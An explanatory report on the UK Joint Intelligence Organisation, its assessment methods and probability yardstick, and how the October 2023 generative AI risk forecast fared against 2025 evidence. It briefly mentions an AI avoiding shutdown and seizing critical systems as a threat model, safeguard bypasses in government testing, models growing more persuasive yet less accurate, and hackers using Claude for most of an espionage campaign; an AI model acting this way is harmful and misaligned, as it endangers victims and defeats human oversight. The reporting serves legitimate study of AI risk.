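# The UK Joint Intelligence Organisation and its assessments of AI threats

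## What is the Joint Intelligence Organisation and how does it reach its judgements?

The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) is the part of the UK Cabinet Office that writes intelligence assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council (the committee of senior ministers that deals with security and foreign policy) and senior officials. Its analysts judge what the material they receive from intelligence agencies, diplomats, outside experts and open sources means, and Whitehall calls the result an all-source assessment. They do not run agents or intercept messages themselves. The most important assessments go to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who review and endorse them before ministers read them.

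Nearly all of this work is secret. People who follow AI risk come across it because in October 2023, a week before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government published papers on the dangers of AI that drew on intelligence assessments. One was a forecast of the risks up to 2025 from generative AI (systems that create new text, images, audio or video). To weigh such a paper, readers need to know who writes British intelligence assessments, who checks them, and what analysts mean by words such as "unlikely".

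### From a 1936 sub-committee to the Iraq dossier

The Joint Intelligence Committee is older than the organisation that now serves it. According to The National Archives' *Central Intelligence Machinery*, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning between the wars, approved an Inter-Service Intelligence Committee in January 1936. By July it had become the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee. Its members were the deputy intelligence directors of the three armed services, who tended to wait for requests from the military planners. It took the name Joint Intelligence Committee in January 1948, while under the Ministry of Defence, and moved back to the Cabinet Office in October 1957.

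The present kind of drafting staff dates from 1968, when the Assessments Staff replaced the Joint Intelligence Staff, formed in 1941, and took on economic intelligence as well. The Foreign Office supplied the JIC's chair until after the 1983 Franks report on the Falklands War, when the post passed to the Cabinet Office. The National Archives uses "Joint Intelligence Organisation" as the collective name for the JIC's secretariat, the Assessments Staff and a few related posts.

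Intelligence failures over Iraq reshaped the organisation. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, based mainly on JIC assessments (Stinson, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). When the weapons were not found after the invasion of March 2003, Blair appointed a committee under Lord Butler to review the intelligence. The committee reported on 14 July 2004 and found "serious flaws".

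Some of Butler's criticism was that the Secret Intelligence Service had not checked its agents' reports well enough. The rest concerned publication. The UK government's formal reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), reprinted Butler's conclusions and answered them in turn. Butler held that the dossier had not made the JIC's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Butler also thought it was a mistake to announce the JIC as the dossier's author, because the committee's name made the intelligence seem stronger than it was and drew the JIC into a political dispute. Butler suggested that the government of the day could instead write the document, have the JIC clear the intelligence in it, and publish it with an acknowledgement that it drew on intelligence but without ascribing it to the JIC. Ministers promised that any future publication would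 keep their own case separate from the JIC's assessment. Butler's formula is relevant to the AI papers of 2023 because it allows a British government paper to rest on intelligence without any intelligence body signing it.

Butler also noticed that analysts wary of repeating earlier misjudgements tended to overcorrect by leaning towards worst cases. These then lost their caveats and became the accepted view. The government replied that the JIC would normally give the most likely case, and would say clearly when it was describing the worst case. That rule matters for any subject where the worst case is dramatic and there is little evidence.

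The 2005 reply also brought organisational changes. The Assessments Staff grew by about a third and gained a team whose regular job was to review and challenge JIC assessments. An officer with scientific experience joined the analysts working on weapons of mass destruction. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to oversee methods, training and careers for analysts across government. The post and its team are now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) and are part of the JIO.

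### Who runs it and who watches it

One person chairs the JIC and heads the JIO. The UK government's *New Head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation Appointed*, issued in May 2026, announced that the Cabinet Secretary had appointed Adrian Bird to both jobs from 3 July, replacing Madeleine Alessandri, who was retiring after three years. Bird had been Chief of Defence Intelligence since 2022, the first civilian in that post, and had previously spent much of his career at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By July, the government's official biography, *Adrian Bird CB*, listed him as chair. The chair answers to the Prime Minister for the JIC's work and reports to the Cabinet Secretary. Because the same person manages the people who draft assessments and presides over their approval, much of the independent checking has to come from the committee's other members.

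The UK government tasks the JIO with assessing threats to the UK and its interests overseas, giving early warning of new ones, and monitoring the quality of intelligence assessment across government. The JIO works beside the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates policy and supports the National Security Adviser. In principle, the Secretariat helps ministers decide what to do, and the JIO tells them what is going on. The division is slightly less clear in the 2026 announcement, which describes Bird's team as "helping to develop government policies" as well as producing assessments.

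The JIO is also distinct from the agencies that collect intelligence. *National Intelligence Machinery*, a public UK government booklet from 2006, describes their roles. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) gathers secret foreign intelligence, from human sources among others. GCHQ intercepts communications. The Security Service (MI5) investigates terrorism, espionage and other covert threats to national security. MI6 and GCHQ mainly circulate single-source reports, which the JIO's analysts compare with all the other available information. Other bodies also assess intelligence. MI5 mostly issues assessed intelligence, Defence Intelligence in the Ministry of Defence writes all-source assessments, and the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre does the same for international terrorism. When a government document refers to "intelligence assessments" without naming an author, they may therefore come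 from the JIO or from one of these other bodies.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, a cross-party group with access to highly classified material, oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation. In 2006 the committee's statutory remit covered only the three agencies, and it examined the JIC and the Assessments Staff by agreement with the government. The organisation now describes itself simply as overseen by the committee. Members must keep what they learn confidential, and in 2006 their annual reports went to Parliament only after sensitive passages were removed, so the public learns little from this oversight about any particular assessment.

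*Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* (Hodgkin and Kelsey, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Government think tank, presented the JIO and JIC as a model that domestic policy lacks. Hodgkin and Kelsey praised the JIO's independence, which they thought the Iraq inquiries had strengthened, and the JIC chair's guaranteed place at National Security Council meetings. But they thought the JIC and JIO knew less about economics than about defence and intelligence.

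### How an assessment comes together

The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) compares its work to a jigsaw. Analysis means finding the pieces and fitting them together, while assessment means saying what the whole picture is, even when some pieces are missing, and adding what the JIO calls the "so what?" for decision-makers. For example, an analyst might establish that a hostile group has been using a certain AI tool, and for what purpose. The assessment would be a view on whether that makes an attack more likely, and how soon.

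Suppose the National Security Council asks whether that group will use AI to plan an attack within two years. The government has described how it handles such questions, mainly in the 2006 booklet, though some details may have changed since.

Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), an assessment should normally answer a stated request from a customer, though analysts may start one on their own initiative, especially to give early warning. The Assessments Staff then write a draft, drawing on agency reports, diplomatic telegrams and open sources. The JIO also consults academics, think tanks, companies and foreign partners. In 2006 the Assessments Staff were mostly on loan from other departments and services; the government now describes the JIO as a mix of data scientists, analysts, economists and national security professionals.

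When drafting, analysts must follow PHIA's standards, which require them to resist pressure to shape a judgement to suit a policy. They must weigh rival hypotheses, particularly when forecasting or when an improbable event would do great damage, and keep a fully referenced version so that others can trace each judgement to its evidence. Each judgement must also be falsifiable, which for PHIA means that it contains a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. An analyst could therefore write "The group is unlikely to use AI to plan an attack before the end of 2028", but not "AI could help terrorists", because no event would show the second claim to be wrong.

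The draft next goes to a Current Intelligence Group, where experts from the relevant departments and agencies challenge it, line by line if they see fit. The paper then goes to the JIC, whose members in 2006 included the heads of the three agencies, the Chief of Defence Intelligence and senior officials from the Foreign Office, Home Office, Treasury and other departments. Hodgkin and Kelsey note that the JIC's conclusions also present disagreements, so members do not have to be unanimous. A later official review, the UK government's *Supporting the National Security Council*, recommended that the most senior members meet monthly on the Council's main concerns and leave other papers to their deputies. It also recommended fewer full JIC papers and more short briefs.

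The finished assessment goes to Number 10, ministers and senior policy makers. Since the Butler Review, its front page has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying intelligence, a senior witness told the Iraq Inquiry (*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). Some papers do not go through the JIC. In 2006, for example, the Chief of the Assessments Staff could issue urgent updates and some other papers on personal authority. JIO assessments are therefore distinct from JIC assessments, which alone carry the agreement of the whole committee.

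### What "unlikely" means

Ordinary readers disagree widely about what words like "probable" mean, so British analysts use the probability yardstick, a scale that ties a small set of terms to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to the UK government's *Defence Intelligence* (2023), and an updated form later spread across the assessment community. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current official version. The right-hand column below adds a plain reading of each range.

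| Term | Probability | In plain odds |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Up to about 1 in 20 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | 1 in 4 to roughly 1 in 3 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | 2 in 5 to just short of even |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% | Slightly better than even to 3 in 4 |
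| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | 4 in 5 to 9 in 10 |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | 19 in 20 or better |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The government left gaps between the ranges for the same reason, to avoid "a false impression of accuracy". Bands that touched would imply that an analyst can tell 37% from 38%. With gaps, the analyst still has to decide whether an event is unlikely or a realistic possibility, but does not have to argue over the exact border between the two.

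"Unlikely" is the term on the yardstick that differs most from everyday speech. Many people use the word for something they do not expect to see. On the yardstick, it means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent, so if analysts judge well, roughly that share of the events they call unlikely will happen. A single such event is therefore weak evidence that the analysts were wrong, and a planner who ignores everything marked "unlikely" will be caught out fairly often.

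"Realistic possibility" can mislead in the other direction, because it sounds like a warning that something may well happen but means on the scale that the event is less likely than not. The yardstick has no term for certainty, and none for an even chance, since one range stops just below 50% and the next starts at about 55%. It is meant to eliminate "might" used without a probability range, as in "if one thing were to occur, another might follow", because the reader can sense a judgement in such a sentence but can't tell what it is.

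An assessment is supposed to convey analytic confidence as well as probability. The UK government defines analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations under the judgement. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. For example, the chance of rolling a six on a die is about 17%, so an analyst could call it "highly unlikely" with high confidence, because everything relevant about dice is known. The same analyst might give a coup in a closed state the same probability on the strength of two old reports, but confidence would be low, and a single new report could change the judgement considerably. At least the third factor counted against high confidence in judgements about AI in 2023, because the field was changing by the month.

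The scale seems to have been stable over the relevant period. In February 2023 the government described a yardstick with seven ranges and gaps between them, and the March 2025 text has the same design. A June 2026 archived copy of the UK government's page for that guidance listed no updates since first publication. Readers can reasonably apply the table's values to yardstick terms in a British assessment from late 2023, unless the document gives its own.

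### AI in the JIO's own work

The JIO includes AI among its subjects only by implication. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists "emerging technology" among the issues to which it applies "a national security lens", along with economic and health security and climate change. The JIC's terms of reference, in the UK government's *Joint Intelligence Committee*, have long covered scientific and technical matters and early warning of threats in those fields. Neither text mentions AI by name, but they establish that the JIO may assess AI threats and would be expected to. They do not state what it has concluded.

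More is public about AI as a tool for analysts. In 2023 the JIO and GCHQ commissioned a study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what analysts should tell a minister who will act on a judgement that rests partly on the output of a machine-learning system. It does not cover wider threats from AI.

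From June 2023 to January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials, and then ran a tabletop exercise. In the exercise, 16 senior officials faced a simulated election security crisis and had to respond to assessments based on the output of a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

Hughes and colleagues used PHIA's own standards to argue for using AI. Assessments should draw on all relevant information, but there is now far more of it than people can read, so an organisation that refuses to use AI risks breaching the standard of comprehensiveness. The other standards count against using it. An analyst cannot easily audit a conclusion when nobody can see how the system reached it. Where one model's output feeds another, errors can build up unnoticed. A system tuned to familiar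 patterns may keep searching the same kinds of material and miss important information elsewhere, and checking its output by hand can use up the time it saved. Hughes and colleagues also feared that AI would strengthen ordinary human failings. For example, a minister who first reads a machine's prediction of an imminent attack may stay anchored to it after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

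The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to detect that something had happened than in its ability to explain why, and they trusted its findings more when other, interpretable intelligence agreed. Their technical knowledge varied greatly. The study is useful evidence of how senior readers reacted, but the group was small, and the study acknowledges that officials may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. It also records attitudes to the AI of 2023, and the field moves quickly.

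Six recommendations followed. The first was that PHIA, which is part of the JIO, should write guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence, with standard wording for caveats and a threshold above which analysts must tell readers that AI played a part. Assessments should also stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. The other recommendations were a review of analysts' training needs, basic instruction in AI for decision-makers and their staff, short expert briefings offered by the JIO and the National Security Secretariat before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems used in intelligence work, covering robustness, security, transparency and known biases. Human analysts would remain responsible for the final judgement.

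The government welcomed the study on 23 April 2024. In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings, without committing anyone to act on them. Eleven months later the government published PHIA's common standards and its guidance on uncertainty. The proposed wording on AI would most naturally have appeared in these two documents, but neither mentions AI. PHIA may have issued guidance on AI internally, as it does with much else, or may not have written any.

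## What part did UK intelligence play in the October 2023 AI papers?

The UK government said that intelligence assessments went into the AI papers it published before the Bletchley Park summit, but it did not say which body wrote those assessments. The JIO is a plausible author of one of the three papers, the generative AI assessment. Neither the press release, the publication page nor the paper itself names an author, and journalists attributed the paper differently.

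### Three papers in one package

The government announced the papers in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The web page is dated 25 October 2023, but the text refers to Thursday 26 October, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave a speech on AI. The release presented the papers as a single "report" in three parts: the main discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*; the future risks paper, as Annex A; and the generative AI assessment, as Annex B. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

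| | Discussion paper | Future risks paper | Generative AI assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | None beyond the UK government | Government Office for Science | None |
| Length | More than 90 footnotes | More than 130 numbered paragraphs | Six pages, ten numbered paragraphs |
| Period covered | The present and the next several years | To 2030 | To 2025 |
| Main sources | Published research, with comments from eight outside experts | Desk research and more than 50 experts | Research, intelligence assessments, experts and open sources |
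| Disclaimer of government policy | Yes | Yes | None in the paper itself |

The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, argued for more research into AI risk. It attributed recent progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, while better algorithms had cut the computing power needed by roughly half each year. The government expected rapid progress to continue for several years. The paper also listed weaknesses in 2023's models, which invented facts and lost coherence over long tasks. AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) often got stuck in loops.

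The paper covered risks including harm to society, deliberate misuse and loss of control over AI systems. But the government's "overarching risk" was that people would lose trust in the technology and so miss its benefits. The paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the dangers were overstated.

Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper: Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Alexander Babuta, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. The government stressed that the experts had only offered comments and that the paper did not represent their views.

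The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) from evidence its staff gathered between April and September 2023. They asked experts when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, might first appear. The answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science cautioned that many of those who expected it to appear soon had a commercial interest in it.

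GO-Science made headlines by saying there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but it added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The threat would require AI systems to outpace attempts to make them safe, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

GO-Science also sketched five scenarios for 2030, which it set out at length in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). In one, "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many expected. In another, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open-source models do serious harm through misuse and accidents. The scenarios were designed to let officials test their plans against difficult conditions, not to predict the future, so GO-Science left out any new government policy and any largely benign future.

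The UK government added the scenarios to its *Frontier AI* (2023) publication page as Annex C on 28 April 2025. The web versions of the older papers, including *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, now carry that date too. The page's list of changes records only the new annex, so the date does not appear to reflect a revision of the forecasts.

### What the government said about the author

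The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* lists its sources as "existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source". Intelligence assessments are finished products rather than raw reports, so either the JIO, building on its earlier work, or a policy department with access to others' assessments could have written the paper.

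The press release credits GO-Science with the future risks paper but describes the generative AI assessment only as a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments", which leaves the role of UK intelligence unclear. Sunak went further in his speech (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), referring to "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", but that phrase could mean the JIO, the agencies or several bodies together.

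### How the press attributed the papers

The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) credited GO-Science with the forecast that AI would increase the frequency and sophistication of cyberattacks, scams and fraud by 2025. That forecast comes from the generative AI assessment, which the government never attributed to GO-Science. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quoted the same assessment and called it a "paper from the spooks".

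City A.M.'s *No10* correctly attributed the line about an existential threat to GO-Science. But it described the researchers behind the 2030 scenarios as "including UK intelligence experts", although GO-Science said its paper was based on expert engagement and desk research. TechRound, a technology news site, wrote that the government's report drew on "declassified information" from intelligence agencies. That claim does not appear in the press release, and officials can draw on a secret assessment without declassifying any of it.

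According to a WIRED article reposted in AIPressRoom's *The UK Lists Top Nightmare AI Scenarios*, leading AI companies and several government departments, including intelligence agencies, contributed to the report. This description fits the papers as a group better than it fits any one of them. GO-Science consulted people at frontier AI companies for the future risks paper, and Isaac, who reviewed the discussion paper, worked at Google DeepMind. The generative AI assessment mentions "expert insights" but does not say where the experts worked.

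Much of the confusion probably began with the press release, which presented three papers as one report and cited intelligence assessments as a source for the whole report. The Independent, The Herald and City A.M. did not mention the JIO.

### Clues in the text

The generative AI assessment looks like the work of intelligence analysts, though the habits that suggest this are common in Whitehall. Its paragraphs are numbered, it uses terms from the probability yardstick throughout, and one judgement begins "We assess". GO-Science also numbered the paragraphs of its future risks paper and called some developments "almost certain" or "highly likely".

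The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber threats and part of GCHQ, also uses this style. After the summit it published its own forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC said its analysts use the yardstick and combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. It also described its assessment team as part of PHIA, whose standards apply well beyond the JIO. A paper that follows PHIA's conventions could therefore have come from any of several bodies.

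The generative AI assessment also has no confidence ratings, and its text does not explain its probability terms, though PHIA's standards call for both. Some of its forecasts use only "could", such as the one that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. Officials may have simplified a fuller document for the public, so these gaps are only weak evidence against the JIO having written it. The paper also begins and ends with AI's economic benefits, and its conclusion includes a worry that public anxiety could hold back adoption. This is slightly better evidence, because it sounds more like a technology ministry than an intelligence staff.

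The best argument that the JIO led the paper is its breadth, since it covers hacking, fraud, terrorism, political manipulation and infrastructure failures. Of these, the NCSC deals in depth only with hacking, and the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre only with terrorism. Defence Intelligence would be an odd choice to lead a paper that excludes military risks. The JIO's remit covers every subject in the paper, and it was interested in AI at the time. The research it commissioned with GCHQ from Hughes and colleagues was already under way, though it was about AI as a tool for analysts. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose email address appears on the publication page, could equally have assembled the paper from several bodies' contributions.

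Outside researchers may also have influenced the government's paper. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) divided threats into digital, physical and political, much as the government had. They also used the same unusual heading, "Weapon instruction", and likewise concluded that generative AI mostly amplifies existing risks. They worked at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which also carried out the JIO and GCHQ study, and they interviewed more than 50 experts, some of them in government. Their study came out in December, two months after the government's, so either could have influenced the other.

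It is documented that the generative AI paper drew on intelligence assessments. It is reasonable to infer from the JIO's remit that it supplied some of them or helped draft the paper. The evidence does not show that the JIO was the sole author or that the JIC endorsed the paper.

### How openly other assessments named their source

The government has sometimes been much more open. On 29 August 2013, the day the House of Commons voted on military action in Syria, the government published the Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013), a letter from the committee's chairman, Jon Day, to the Prime Minister about a chemical attack near Damascus eight days earlier. Day gave the dates on which the committee had met, reported that every member had agreed its conclusions, and attached its key judgements. The committee thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible, and had high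 confidence in all its assessments except the one about the regime's exact motive.

Day also named the JIO in the letter. The committee had previously concluded that the regime had used lethal chemical weapons on 14 occasions since 2012, and Day explained that this judgement followed the JIO's "exhaustive review" of intelligence reports, diplomatic reporting and open sources.

In 2023 the government kept closer to the advice Lord Butler gave after the Iraq dossier. It acknowledged the use of intelligence but did not put the JIC's name on the paper. Under that approach, one would expect the paper not to say who wrote it, whether or not the JIO did.

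A more recent UK government paper, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, published by the environment department, Defra, in January 2026, is equally anonymous. It names no intelligence body as its author at the outset, where it describes its sources as scientific literature and expert judgement. But it reproduces PHIA's yardstick, rates the confidence of each key judgement and at one point refers to itself as "this intelligence assessment". It also begins the description of its sources with "draws on a broad range of sources", almost the same words as in the generative AI assessment. The similar wording might point to a common author, but it could just as easily be a stock phrase.

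Outsiders also disagreed about who had written the ecosystem paper. The BBC reported in *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns* that it understood the JIC had put the paper together with input from across government. The Ecologist reported in *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'* that Defra had led the work and consulted the JIC, among others. Lieutenant General Richard Nugee told a House of Commons committee that the intelligence agencies had written it, but admitted not knowing how it came to be commissioned. When an MP attributed the assessment to the JIC in a written question that April, the minister, Mary Creagh, called it a "cross-government strategic analysis" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Protection*, 2026).

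The ecosystem paper became public only after the think tank Green Alliance made a freedom of information request, The Ecologist reported. According to BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks*, The Times reported seeing a longer version, with references to food system collapse and even nuclear war that the published text left out. There is no comparable report of a longer, secret version of the generative AI assessment. If one exists, ministers may have read judgements about AI that the public has not.

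## What did the generative AI assessment predict, and was it right?

The generative AI assessment mainly predicted that, up to 2025, generative AI would amplify existing dangers more than it would create new ones. Evidence from 2025 broadly supports this forecast and four narrower ones about how the technology would develop. The forecast on hacking came closest to being wrong, because AI came nearer to automating hacking than many readers would have expected from the word "unlikely". Much of the rest of the assessment can't be scored because it covers only what AI "could" do. In 2026, AI systems overcame several of the weaknesses that had helped the forecasts come true.

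### Scope and main judgement

The UK Government left military uses of generative AI out of the assessment. It defined safety and security as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population". It also limited the assessment to a short period, because AI was developing quickly and had a very wide range of uses, and experts did not agree on how to measure or compare models.

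Within those limits, the government judged that generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. That judgement does not rule out new risks, and the government thought some that nobody had foreseen would "almost certainly" emerge.

The assessment sorts risks into three overlapping domains. It rates digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, as the most likely and most harmful up to 2025, although AI would improve digital defences too. Political and societal risks, such as voter manipulation, would grow as more people used the technology. Physical risks would probably rise as companies built generative AI into infrastructure and buildings, where poor controls could cause failures or let attackers in. The ranking is a little inconsistent, because digital risks come first up to 2025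 but political risks are supposed to become "as significant as digital risks" in the same period.

### Judgements on particular threats

The government expected AI to help unskilled attackers in particular, and that it would almost certainly let them carry out attacks they previously could not. It judged that criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI at the same rate as everyone else, with a few innovative groups moving earlier. Criminals were also highly likely to use it to make fraud, impersonation, voice cloning, child sexual abuse images and ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) more frequent and sophisticated. But they were "less likely" to succeed in creating new kinds of malicious software with it before 2025.

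The government was more tentative about terrorism. It said generative AI had "the potential to enhance" propaganda, recruitment, fundraising, weapons development and attack planning, but that the difficulty of getting materials would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

According to the assessment's cyber section, generative AI could already write deceptive messages tailored to each victim and help attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Experiments in using it to find software flaws or avoid detection were much less mature, and the government assessed that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Putting AI into important systems would also create new targets for attackers, who could, for example, corrupt the data a model learns from or hijack its output.

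The government worried that realistic bots and fake media could distort public debate, manipulate financial markets and undermine criminal trials. Methods of marking AI-made content were in development but unreliable. The government also noted, under the heading "Weapon instruction", that generative AI can help violent groups assemble knowledge about attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. AI companies were building safeguards of varying quality. Attackers would still need components, equipment and practical skill, but these barriers had been falling and AI "could accelerate this trend".

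### Which forecasts can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if it passes PHIA's test of falsifiability by giving an event, a probability and a deadline. The assessment reproduces the probability yardstick in a figure, so terms such as "unlikely" have their usual ranges. "Could" and "has the potential to" have no range, so no outcome can prove forecasts that rely on them wrong.

| Subject | Forecast | Wording | Can it be scored? |
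|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Companies release larger, better language models | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Open models | They overtake the leading commercial models | Highly unlikely | Yes |
| Hacking | Generative AI automates it fully | Unlikely | Yes, given a definition of "fully" |
| Pace of progress | It slows | Unlikely | Yes, given a measure of pace |
| Crime | AI makes fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | Barely: AI's share of any rise is hard to isolate |
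| Other technologies | AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | Barely, for the same reason |
| Surprises | Unforeseen risks emerge | Almost certainly | No: it could hardly fail |
| Terrorism | AI improves propaganda and attack planning | Has the potential to | No |
| Weapon instruction | AI lowers the remaining barriers faster | Could | No |

The deadline is also unclear. Some judgements run "to 2025" and others apply "by 2025", which could mean the start or end of the year. One covers "the next 18 months", which would run from October 2023 to April 2025. The checks below use the end of 2025, because it is the hardest test for a forecast that something will not happen, leaving the most time for the forecast to be proved wrong.

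### Four forecasts against the evidence from 2025

Most of the evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. AISI belongs to the same government that published the forecasts, but it ran its own tests and had no obvious reason to make a two-year-old paper look accurate.

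The assessment's forecast of larger models was very probably right. Companies did release better models. In late 2023 the best ones completed under 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent. The evidence on size is less direct. AISI attributes progress partly to growth in the computing power used for training, but it had to use outside estimates of the scale of some commercial models.

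**Open models**, which anyone can download and modify, were still four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, according to the external data that AISI used. The four-month estimate comes from a set of mainstream benchmarks, and the eight-month estimate from tests of how long a task a model can finish. AISI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily for the mainstream benchmarks, which would make the four-month estimate too low. The best evidence against the forecast is that the gap had narrowed for a year and a half before January 2025. But open models had not overtaken the leaders, so this forecast was right too.

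Whether the prediction about hacking was right depends on what "fully automate" means. AISI tested models on a cyber range, a network of computers set up as a practice target, where an attacker must get through several stages. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages, but success rates on the other two stayed low. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely even by 2027, because skilled people would still have to be involved.

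The strongest evidence on the other side came six months later, when the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It described hackers who had used the company's coding tool to carry out attacks. Claude, Anthropic's main model, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the intrusions, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations. The group breached a small number of them, as Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

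People still did part of the work, so the campaign was not fully automated, but it came much closer than AISI's range results would suggest. AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do, since it does not always give them the best supporting software. Anthropic can see misuse of its own products but not of models that attackers run on their own machines. The forecast seems to have held through 2025, though this is less certain than for the other two.

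**Pace of progress.** The government thought progress was unlikely to slow, and on AISI's measures it did not. In early 2023, models could complete half the time cyber tasks that would take an expert under ten minutes. By mid-2025, they succeeded as often on tasks that would take an expert over an hour, and this task length was doubling about every eight months. The finding is open to doubt mainly because, as the government said in 2023, experts have no agreed measure of progress, and a different measure might show a different trend. For example, models in AISI's tests still could not design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

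### Evidence on the vaguer warnings

The forecast about weapon instruction cannot be scored, but AISI has found relevant evidence. In its research, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. This supports the worry about falling barriers, but it does not show that anyone came close to making a weapon, which would also take materials and equipment.

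AISI's findings match the 2023 caveat that safeguards varied in quality. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but this took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against biological misuse had improved the most.

The evidence on trust in information is mixed. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But it also found that people who researched political issues with chatbots and people who searched the internet both ended up believing less misinformation, by almost the same amount. AISI notes that other studies have reached different conclusions. About 13 per cent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election research in the week before the 2024 general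 election.

The main judgement, that AI would amplify existing threats, held up well for cyber threats in 2025. In a May paper, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to scout victims, deceive them, write basic malware and sort stolen data, all of which they had done without it. It expected AI to enhance existing techniques through 2027, and had made a similar forecast in January 2024. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the NCSC's analysts follow the same PHIA standards and may have seen some of the same intelligence. Ministers were more open about the NCSC paper's origins. Tech Monitor quoted Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, calling it a declassified "intelligence assessment".

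### Three forecasts and a Brier score

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

The yardstick gives ranges, so the calculation below uses their midpoints. It leaves out the forecast about the pace of progress because there is no agreed way to measure that pace.

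| Event | Forecast | Happened by the end of 2025? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies release larger models | 97.5% | Yes | 0.001 |
| Open models overtake the leaders | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The mean score is about 0.04, far better than 0.25. If the campaign reported by Anthropic counted as full automation, the third score would rise to 0.49 and the mean to about 0.17.

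A mean of 0.04 is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because it covers only three forecasts, the ones that happened to be easy to check. Two were also easy to make, since few people following AI in October 2023 doubted that bigger models were coming. An informed outsider would be a more useful comparison than a coin toss. Someone who had given the three events 99, 5 and 10 per cent would have scored better, at about 0.004, without necessarily understanding AI more than the government did.

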